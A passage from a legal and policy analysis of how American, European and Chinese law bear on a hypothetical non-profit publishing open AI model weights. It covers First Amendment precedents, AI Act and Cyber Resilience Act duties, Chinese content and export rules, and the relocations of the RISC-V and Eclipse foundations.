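The main constitutional argument against a limit on publishing weights comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a student. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It also found that officials had too much discretion, no firm deadline and no effective supervision by the courts.

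In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law.

The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Bernstein's case, now applies the principle that "code is speech" to AI models. It calls export controls especially suspect when the government imposes them unilaterally and without clear and fair standards. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models are close to "pure speech", because people build them from expression and use them to produce more. On that view, the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test to restrict them.

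The precedents are weaker than their reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Junger* is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, but it concerned source code, which people write and read. People don't read model weights to learn what their makers think, and *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine.

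In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) likewise think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which courts distrust.

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Courts also defer to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching listed terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations. The ban left people free to speak independently but not in coordination with a listed group. The Linux Foundation draws a similar distinction between receiving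 a patch and discussing it. The First Amendment is therefore a poor defence for a maintainer who helps a sanctioned company.

The non-profit would also have to keep its arguments consistent. Telling a court that its weights express human choices strengthens its claim to copyright in them. But if it has argued elsewhere that an automatic process produced the weights, the government will cite that argument against it. The right to publish does not depend on copyright, since people have a right to publish plenty of material that nobody can copyright, including facts. Still, a judge who thinks that no person chose the numbers is less likely to find that they convey a message.

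Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and allow prompt review by a court. A licensing law with these features would have a better chance in court and be fairer to developers. The June letter gave Commerce no deadline for restoring access.

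The defence is strongest for the non-profit's code, papers and training recipe, which are much closer than the weights to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. If the government blocked only the weights of a fully open model, someone with the recipe, the data and $1 million for computing could train a near equivalent abroad. A control on weights alone would therefore achieve little at this scale, though few people could repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions.

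### What would settle the exposure

OFAC could remove much of the uncertainty about sanctions by issuing a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use, for public work on open-source projects. It has done something similar for publishing. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an American engineering society, that editing a manuscript from a sanctioned country such as Iran could be a forbidden service, even though publishing a finished one was legal. Publishers protested, and in 2004 OFAC accepted peer review and ordinary editing, then issued a general licence. Reviewing a patch is much like editing a manuscript. OFAC might still exclude patches that support a listed company's products, but a licence would at least let volunteers answer each other's questions.

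BIS could clarify whether posting unreleased weights ever needs permission under the export rules, and whether a behavioural-use licence prevents weights from counting as published. It could also say that testing a model before release does not negate the intention to publish it, so that projects that test first are no worse off than those that don't.

Only a court can settle the constitutional question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June directive, but the case concerns a hosted model and may be moot now that Commerce has withdrawn the requirement. A better test would come from a project that asked BIS whether it could publish a particular set of weights, was refused and sued, as Bernstein did. A constitutional claim is the most promising one because Congress has exempted export decisions from most ordinary judicial review. BIS has little reason to refuse such a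 request while open models remain below the level it fears. The first ruling may well therefore concern a model far more dangerous than the non-profit's, and judges may be less sympathetic to its publisher.

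## How European and Chinese law reach a project from abroad

The US Commerce Department can give orders to the Delaware non-profit because it is an American legal person. The European Union and China have no such authority over it, but both regulate what anyone offers in their markets, and people there can download its model. Moving the non-profit elsewhere would not free it from these rules.

### When a free download enters the EU market

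The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The hypothetical model's training took seven times that amount. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

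The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that places a model on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever it is based. If the non-profit uploads its weights to a public site, the non-profit is the provider, not the site. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. For a directed fund, the provider would probably be its host foundation.

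A non-profit that does not trade should still assume that the Act applies to its model, unless it built the model solely for scientific research, which the Act excludes. The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", but it adds that the supply may be free of charge. It also has an exemption for open-source models, which a developer loses by charging for the model. If free release were never commercial, that exemption would cover almost nothing.

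The non-profit could also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU in its licence. Tencent has done this with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licences do not apply in the EU. A company that still built such a model into a product for the EU market would itself become the model's provider. But a licence that excludes the EU discriminates against groups of people, so it could not meet the Open Source Definition.

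### What open release removes

The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It covers the model's design, training, testing, data, computing power and energy use. The provider must also give companies that want to build on the model documents explaining its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

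| Duty | After a qualifying open-source release | If the model poses systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Removed | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Removed | Applies |
| Representative in the EU | Removed | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security measures | Does not arise | Applies |

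The copyright policy is the more demanding of the two duties that remain. The non-profit must identify and respect copyright owners' requests to keep their work out of text and data mining, as Apertus did with robots.txt files. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), this duty applies wherever the training took place. An American court might therefore find the training fair use while the Commission found that the non-profit had broken the AI Act. But the duty's worldwide reach comes from the Act's introductory recitals, and copyright law normally governs only copying within a country's own territory, so a provider could challenge that reach in court.

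The summary is easier to provide. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission published a template for it on 24 July 2025. Like the summary California requires, it adds little work for a fully open project and more for one that releases only weights.

A model that poses a systemic risk loses the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if the model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, that much compute would cost the non-profit about $14 million, which a well-funded foundation might one day spend. If a project generates 100 private sample answers and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100 toward the total. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if its abilities or impact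 match those of the most advanced models.

A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not begun. It may contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but not by citing its safeguards. It must then evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. An open project would have to do most of this before release, since it may never hear of an incident involving someone else's copy.

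### What applies in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a foundation with revenue of €5 million, 3% would be €150,000, so the limit would be €15 million. Any fine would have to be proportionate and would surely be far lower.

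The European Commission might find it difficult to collect a fine from an American non-profit. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines, and the open-source exemption means the non-profit doesn't have to appoint a representative in Europe whom the Commission could approach. But the Commission can still put pressure on the non-profit by ordering its model off the market, because European companies would then hesitate to build on it.

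Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models probably include BLOOM, whose 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens give about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Because BigScience had no legal entity, the Commission would first have to decide who the provider is, and Hugging Face is an obvious candidate.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots. In summer 2026 the EU delayed some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus law (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, including many in law enforcement and employment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products start in August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, providers have had to mark generated content so that software can detect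 it, and nobody may market a system that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images.

Publishing a file of weights does not by itself make the non-profit the provider of a system. If it also put a public chatbot on its website, it would have to tell European users they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious, and mark the chatbot's answers. Open-source status does not remove these duties.

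The high-risk rules will also bind some people whom a licence cannot. If the police contractor in the earlier example worked for a European force, it would probably have statutory duties from December 2027, regardless of who produced the weights or what anyone agreed to.

### Usage restrictions and the exemption

A project with a behavioural-use licence may lose the open-source exemption, depending on which part of the European Commission's guidelines takes priority. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions", apart from terms that preserve attribution or require people to share the model on similar terms. Paragraph 83 lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including limits to research or non-commercial use and extra conditions above a certain number of users, as in Meta's Llama licence.

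Under paragraph 84, a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" for fields where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to read paragraph 84 as a narrow exception to paragraph 80. A licence could then ban using the model to develop biological weapons and still qualify. BLOOM's 13 prohibitions are harder to judge. Its ban on generating information for asylum procedures protects fundamental rights, but it also stops an immigration office from translating directions to its waiting room, which looks disproportionate. The clause against breaking any applicable law is not limited to a dangerous field. The Commission has not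 explained whether one excessive clause would disqualify the whole licence.

This makes European law's definition of open source broader than the Open Source Initiative's. A licence with one narrow safety clause might keep the exemption and still fail the Open Source Definition. The non-profit can avoid the question by choosing the Apache licence. If it wants a usage policy in its licence, it should ban few uses and tie each ban to a serious, identifiable risk.

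Even a wrong guess would not be very expensive. The non-profit would have to write two sets of documentation and pay a representative, but it would have to produce the copyright policy and data summary either way.

How the non-profit distributes the model could matter as much as the licence. The Commission accepts reasonable safety checks on users if they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. With such checks, the non-profit would probably lose its publication exclusion under American export rules. The Commission also treats requiring personal data like charging a price, unless the data are used only for the model's security. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to accept terms before downloading, and gives publishers those users' usernames and email addresses. A foundation might want these records to prove in court that a user had agreed to the usage policy,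 but it could lose the European exemption by collecting them for that purpose.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Most people who retrain an open model do not become its provider. The Commission gives that status only to those whose changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

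For the hypothetical model, one-third of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is 2.4 × 10^23. Each further token takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 operations, so

2.4 × 10^23 ÷ (4.8 × 10^10) = 5 × 10^12,

or 5 trillion tokens. A start-up would have to spend about $333,000 on computing to reach this point. If it fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens instead, it would use about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

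The threshold can be much lower if a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute. The Commission then substitutes one-third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk and one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modifier of an 8-billion-parameter model without systemic risk would reach the substitute threshold after training on about 700 billion tokens. By publishing its parameter and token counts, the non-profit lets people who build on its model use about seven times as much compute before they reach the threshold.

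Developers who cross the threshold take on duties only for their modification. If they trained the model on 6 trillion more tokens and released the result under Apache, they would need a copyright policy and a summary for the new data, but not for the original 15 trillion tokens. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one did too, and the developers would have all the extra duties that apply to such models.

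The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A few dollars' worth of training can remove a model's refusals, which might alter its risks far more than training it on 5 trillion tokens of Wikipedia and news. The Commission calls its compute threshold indicative, so it could still treat someone who made a cheap but dangerous change as a provider. It prefers a test that small developers can apply themselves, and it expects that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

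Successive modifications are harder to classify. If one group trains the hypothetical model on 4 trillion further tokens and a second group then adds another 4 trillion, neither has used a third of the original compute, so on a simple reading neither is a provider. Together they have used more than half, and the model may have changed a great deal. The guidelines do not state whether the second group should add the first group's training to its own.

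### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of software and connected devices. It places its main duties on manufacturers, who must assess their products' security risks and normally provide fixes for at least five years. It protects people who give software away more carefully than the AI Act does. Supplying free software that its makers do not monetise is not a commercial activity under the Cyber Resilience Act, even if companies pay for the software's development. Contributors also have no duties for a project they do not control.

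That would have left no one responsible for a free component used in thousands of commercial products. The EU therefore created the category of "open-source software steward", a legal person that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Such support can include hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the definition is broad enough to cover the Linux, Eclipse and Apache foundations. The OpenClaw Foundation would probably qualify too, since companies build on its software and help fund it.

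A steward must:

- write down a cybersecurity policy that helps developers to build secure software, handle weaknesses and share information about them
- cooperate with market surveillance authorities and show them the policy on request
- report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developing the software.

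The European Commission confirms that authorities cannot fine stewards for breaching the Act. Most well-run foundations already have something like the required policy. The reporting duty could be harder to meet, because a foundation must keep somebody available to recognise an attack and notify the authorities quickly, and many projects rely on volunteers for this.

According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had to report under the Act since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The article that extends reporting to stewards has no earlier starting date, so their duty appears to begin in 2027, though a cautious foundation would prepare sooner.

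It is uncertain whether the Act covers an AI project's weights. The Act defines software as computer code, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation would classify a file of weights as data. The programs that train and run the model are clearly software, so the non-profit could have a steward's duties for the code but not for the weights. The Act was written to address security flaws, such as a bug that might let an attacker take over a user's computer, rather than models that give dangerous advice.

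Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the non-profit would become a manufacturer if it charged for the software or required personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A compulsory email form could therefore have more serious consequences under this Act than under the AI Act. Donations and optional paid support are usually safe, although support priced above cost is a risk under the Cyber Resilience Act.

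Contributors who fork the code and run the project as private individuals have no steward's duties, because only a legal person can be a steward. If they set up a foundation, the foundation may have those duties.

### Chinese rules on what a model may say

China regulates chatbots and similar services mainly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and products that the developer does not offer to that public. Publishing weights on an American site probably does not bring the non-profit under the Measures, but running a chatbot for Chinese users would.

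A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent its service from generating banned material, including incitement to overthrow the state, false information and obscene content. It must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. If banned content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the fault by retraining the model or by other means, and report the matter.

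In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these broad duties into pass marks for companies preparing their assessments. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets tests at several stages:

1. Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful.
2. After collection, people inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must pass.
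3. The developer puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

Some of the questions in the last set concern China's political system and history, so a developer has to train the model to answer them acceptably and cannot pass by teaching it to avoid politics altogether. If the training text has 15 trillion tokens, the automatic check alone would cover at least 1.5 trillion of them.

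China's rules regulate training more closely than the AI Act does, and they set part of a model's alignment policy. For a model like the hypothetical one, the EU requires a copyright policy and a public summary but lets the project decide what its model should say about politics.

Foreigners often download weights shaped by Chinese rules, because a Chinese company has little reason to train a separate model for users abroad. People who ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers, without the company's online filters, found that it still avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen killings of 1989 or gave the official line on them. Developers abroad can retrain such a model, but they first have to notice what needs changing.

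Influence in the other direction depends on Chinese companies. If a firm in Shanghai wants to offer the non-profit's model as a public chatbot, the Apache licence lets it retrain the model to pass the tests, and the firm, not the non-profit, answers to the regulator. The 2024 document also directed companies that build on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, which would put an unfiled foreign model at a disadvantage. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. Hugging Face has been largely unreachable from mainland China since 2023, so many developers there use domestic copies and sites.

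### Chinese limits on release abroad

Beijing also wants more control over models that leave the country. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three unnamed people described the meetings, which the Commerce Ministry led. Two of them said the talks covered open as well as closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future releases. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences.

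On 16 October the ministry formally proposed a draft revision of its catalogue of controlled technologies, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence, as CGTN (2025) explained when the ministry last revised the catalogue.

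*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters and some models with world-leading abilities. It would also ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. The hypothetical model, with 8 billion parameters, is 1/250 of the size limit, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is well above it. Because parameter count measures only size, a developer could stay below the limit by training a smaller model for longer, though officials could still restrict that model for its abilities.

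The draft leaves considerable room for open models, despite the alarm it caused. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. It also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, which let programs use a hosted model. Foreigners could therefore still use a Chinese developer's new models on its servers, even if the rules stopped them from downloading those models. That would suit a government that wants its companies to earn money abroad without giving away their best technology.

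At least one Chinese developer kept publishing while the rules were in draft. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in the same month. A single release is weak evidence of what companies will do once they need a licence.

These controls could affect the non-profit even if it never used a Chinese model. If a contributing engineer in Shenzhen sent colleagues in Delaware an unpublished training method on the restricted list, that could be an export, and the engineer would bear most of the risk because they live in China. Publishing the method first might not help, because the publication could itself be an export. American law is similarly unclear about whether releasing previously private weights is an export. The project should at least ask contributors in China whether they may share unpublished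 work before relying on it.

### The decisions to watch

The Commission could settle most of the doubts about licences under European law by adding BLOOM's licence, or a shorter list of safety terms, to its examples of what does and does not qualify. It has promised to review the guidelines as it gains experience. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions, including some about fine-tuned models, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* notes. A worked example in which two parties modify a model in turn would be a useful addition.

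Guidance can change, though, and a provider that disagreed with it would have to go to court. The most informative case would be an appeal by a non-profit that the Commission had fined after it claimed the exemption under a behavioural-use licence. The EU's judges could then decide both whether the licence qualified and whether the free release was a commercial activity. The Commission may focus on large companies in its first years, which would leave small projects relying on the guidelines for some time.

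The Commission could settle the question under the Cyber Resilience Act by stating whether weights are software. In China, much depends on the final version of the catalogue, now that consultation on the draft has closed (on 15 November), and then on how the ministry handles its first applications. If Moonshot applies to publish a successor to K3 and receives a licence within weeks, simplified licensing will be working roughly as promised. If the ministry leaves the application unanswered for a year, foreign projects that build on Chinese weights will have to plan for getting no new ones.

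## What changes when a foundation relocates

Relocation means moving a foundation's legal seat to another country. It hardly changes the foundation's duties under European and Chinese law, but it can weaken the former home country's authority over the foundation. Two American foundations relocated in 2020. One had members who feared US trade restrictions, and the other was growing mostly in Europe.

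### RISC-V leaves Delaware

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that software uses to control a processor. Companies can design chips around it without paying the licence fees that Intel or Arm would charge. The RISC-V Foundation, a Delaware non-profit set up in 2015, published the standard and controlled the trademark, but did not own the technology.

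In December 2018 the foundation announced that it would look for a neutral country. A year later, Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reported that members around the world had told the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, that if it were not incorporated in the United States, "we would be a lot more comfortable". The board approved the move unanimously, although all seven directors were based in North America. Redmond said the foundation had faced no restrictions so far and that she did not yet see a "credible threat", but she wanted "an insurance policy". She would not name the members who had prompted the move.

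*Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states more specifically that the organisation left to avoid breaching US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. RISC-V International, the new Swiss body, denies that it moved because of any one country, company or event. The dates partly support the denial, since the foundation announced its search five months before the US government put Huawei on the Entity List. But members had reason to worry before then, because in April 2018 Washington had cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American parts, and ZTE's chip subsidiary was one of the foundation's top-tier members.

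The Swiss association was formed in March 2020, and every member had to rejoin. According to the foundation's email to members, which a Chinese electronics site reprinted in *RISC-V基金会正式宣布:总部迁往瑞士* (2020), the American body immediately stopped renewing memberships and credited unused fees to the new ones. From 1 September, only members of the Swiss association could take part in members' activities. *Welcoming RISC-V International Board Members* (Redmond, 2020) introduced its first board of 16 directors. Huawei, Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences now had seats alongside Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

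Some of the organisation stayed American after the move because the Linux Foundation, which had begun supporting RISC-V in November 2018, continued to provide services that may include accounting, member management, infrastructure and legal work. RISC-V International says the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions" and only reduces uncertainty about future ones.

### Did the move bring members?

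Membership rose steeply after the move, but it had also risen steeply before.

| Date | Seat | Members |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Delaware | More than 235 |
| November 2019 | Delaware | More than 325 |
| Early 2020 | Delaware | More than 500 |
| December 2020 | Switzerland | 1,000 to 1,400 |
| 2025 | Switzerland | More than 4,600 |

The RISC-V Foundation's membership had already more than doubled in a year when it announced the first of these figures (RISC-V Foundation, 2019), and most of that growth came before anyone mentioned leaving. Membership had doubled again by the time it passed 500 (RISC-V Foundation, 2020), before the Swiss association existed. Some of those new members may have joined because they expected the move.

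A simpler explanation for the jump during 2020 is that the Swiss association let individuals join free. Of the 1,000 members that RISC-V International (2020) counted in early December, only 222 were organisations. A presentation by RISC-V International (2021) puts the total for that month at nearly 1,400, but its categories include only 241 organisations. Reuters had counted more than 325 paying "companies or other entities" a year earlier. The counts may define members differently, and some companies were probably slow to sign new papers, but there is no evidence here that organisations rushed to join after the move to Switzerland.

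Later growth also happened because companies wanted to avoid Arm's fees and the Chinese government promoted RISC-V as a way to depend less on American technology. By 2025, 12 of the 24 premier members were Chinese and nine were American, according to CSIS.

The best evidence that the move mattered is that some members had cited possible disruption as a reason to hold back investment, according to the email to members. That makes it plausible that relocation kept members who might otherwise have left or started a rival standard. Evidence that it attracted new members would have to come from companies that refused to join the Delaware body, joined the Swiss one, and could explain why.

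### Congress turns to the participants

American politicians objected from the start. Senator Tom Cotton told Reuters in 2019 that moving to keep Chinese members was "short-sighted at best", and he was even angrier that public money might have helped develop the technology. The Pentagon's research agency, which had funded some later RISC-V work, replied that it had intended the results to be public.

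Four years later, in 2023, 17 members of Congress from both parties signed the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design*. According to WTTL's *China hawks call for controls on open source chip design*, they wanted the Commerce Department to require Americans to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V. In April 2024 the department said it was reviewing the security risks. No licence requirement is known to have followed.

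RISC-V's move to Switzerland probably restricts the US government less than CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, believes. CSET argues that the move "severely limits" what Washington can do, because BIS, the US export-control agency, cannot stop a body abroad from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies. It sees restricting American participants as the agency's only clear option. But published technology falls outside the export rules, so BIS would have struggled to stop publication in Delaware as well. RISC-V also keeps its working groups non-confidential, which it could have done from any country, and this makes it harder to call their discussions a transfer of secret technology.

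The lawmakers' proposal would have affected RISC-V despite the relocation, because it was aimed at people. Andrew Huang, an American hardware designer living in Singapore, opposed it in bunnie studios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* and noted that he remains subject to US law. The association's board chair is a vice president of the US company Qualcomm. According to CSET, controls on Huawei in 2019 forced American companies out of important telecommunications standards bodies until BIS made an exception for standards work.

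### Eclipse moves to Brussels

The Eclipse Foundation hosts several hundred open-source projects, including the programming tool it is named after. Its director gave a commercial reason for leaving Delaware. The foundation had 170 member organisations and more than 900 committers (programmers with permission to change a project's code) in Europe (Eclipse Foundation, 2020). Most of its growth was already European, and it hoped that being based in Europe would bring more. In January 2021 it announced that it had established a Belgian non-profit association, with Bosch, Daimler TSS, IBM and SAP as founding members.

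When the Eclipse Foundation relocated to Belgium, few people noticed a difference in their daily work. About two-thirds of the staff were in Canada and a third in Europe, and nobody had to move. The administrative base stayed in Ottawa. The Delaware corporation also continued, with the Belgian association as a member with seats on its board. Control of the trademarks and core policies went to Brussels, according to the foundation's *EU Announcement FAQs*. Projects could also choose a new code-hosting service on servers in Europe.

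Moving to Belgium changed who votes in the Eclipse Foundation. Belgian law requires the general assembly of members to approve the budget, the accounts and the auditors, which the American board had decided alone. Because committers far outnumbered corporate members, the foundation gave votes in the assembly only to paying companies. Committers kept their seats on the board but lost their direct vote on changes to the bylaws. A community that relocates to escape a government should read the new bylaws closely, because its members may lose power.

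Eclipse did not present its move as protection from the US government, so the move is poor evidence that relocation provides such protection. It does show that a foundation can change its legal home with little disruption when hardly any of its staff are in the country it is leaving.

### How a foundation moves

Delaware law allows a corporation to transfer its seat abroad directly, but RISC-V and Eclipse each created a new body and moved the members across. The hypothetical non-profit would do this as follows:

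1. Its supporters found a Swiss association. This becomes a legal person when they adopt written articles that state its purpose, without a permit from the state.
2. The Delaware board approves the plan. If members elect the board, a majority of them must also approve a transfer of substantially all the assets. At Eclipse the board was unanimous, and 97% of the members' votes backed the changes to the American bylaws.
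3. Members join the new body and sign its agreements. Eclipse needed new membership and committer agreements, though existing contributor agreements stayed valid.
4. The Delaware corporation assigns its trademark, web domain and contracts. The supplier of computing power will usually have to consent to a new customer.
5. The corporation closes, or continues with a smaller role.

A foundation's money is harder to move than its trademarks. If the non-profit is a 501(c)(3) charity, its assets must permanently serve its charitable purpose. It may make a grant to a Swiss body with the same purpose, but its directors must retain control over how the grant is used and check the results. If a donor gave money for a narrower purpose, such as training students in Michigan, the directors need permission from the donor or a court to use it differently. State attorneys general can challenge an improper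 transfer. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year before agreeing, in October 2025, not to oppose it. Eclipse's American body is a trade association, which faces looser limits, so its move is a weak precedent for a charity.

Tax status does not transfer either. The Swiss association would have to persuade a canton's tax office that it serves the public, and one that mainly served its members' businesses would probably fail. RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2022) lets the board appoint a director resident in Switzerland if Swiss law or tax rules require one. American individuals normally cannot deduct gifts to a foreign charity. The project could keep the Delaware corporation to collect those gifts, but part of its money would then stay under American control.

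### What stays within American reach

U.S. sanctions bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. If the Swiss association wanted to sign a contract with a sanctioned company, its American directors generally could not vote for it or help arrange it. The association could exclude them from the decision, but that would be difficult if its only expert on training data were American.

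US sanctions also bind American donors and service companies. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, but Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software. A relocated AI project that keeps its weights on Hugging Face, its code on GitHub and its accounts with the Linux Foundation would also risk losing access to those services.

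Payments in dollars usually pass through American banks. In 2017 CSE TransTel, a Singapore company with no American seat, agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million because its dollar payments to suppliers for Iranian projects had made American banks break the sanctions. RISC-V International still sets its membership fees in dollars, up to $250,000 a year, according to its *Benefits of Membership*.

Chips may be the strongest tie to the United States for a project that trains models. Even the Swiss team behind Apertus used chips from Nvidia. A relocated project can keep using chips already installed, but the US government can affect the supply of the next generation.

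### The rule on rented chips

American export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) tries to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

The rule applies to the supply of the chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the Nvidia H100 this gives

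990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip,

so the limit is about 760 chips. The hypothetical non-profit trained its model on 1,000. A Chinese company could train the same model on 750 chips in four weeks instead of three and stay below the limit, because the rule counts capacity, not total work. However, an operator may have to add all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for "companies", while the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes it as applying to "an entity".

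Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Their operators will presumably start asking customers where they are headquartered. An association has no parent company, and RISC-V International's members own none of its assets, so whether the rule applies to a foundation probably depends on the foundation's own headquarters. The rule would then apply to a foundation in Hong Kong but not to one in Zurich. The Zurich foundation would still need to be careful about lending its rented chips to a Chinese member, since the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

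The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many users with American headquarters. If the non-profit bought its own chips for a data centre in Singapore, it could lose that exclusion by leaving Delaware.

### From Delaware to Zurich

Suppose the non-profit becomes a Swiss association, transfers its assets and closes the Delaware corporation. Its contributors stay where they are.

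| Change | Exposure | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Orders to the foundation as an American legal person | A US agency must act through people, suppliers or goods |
| Ends | OFAC's rules for Americans, as they bind the foundation | OFAC could still put the association itself on its list |
| Remains | American maintainers' personal duties | These follow citizenship and residence |
| Remains | Export rules on unreleased weights from the United States | These follow the weights |
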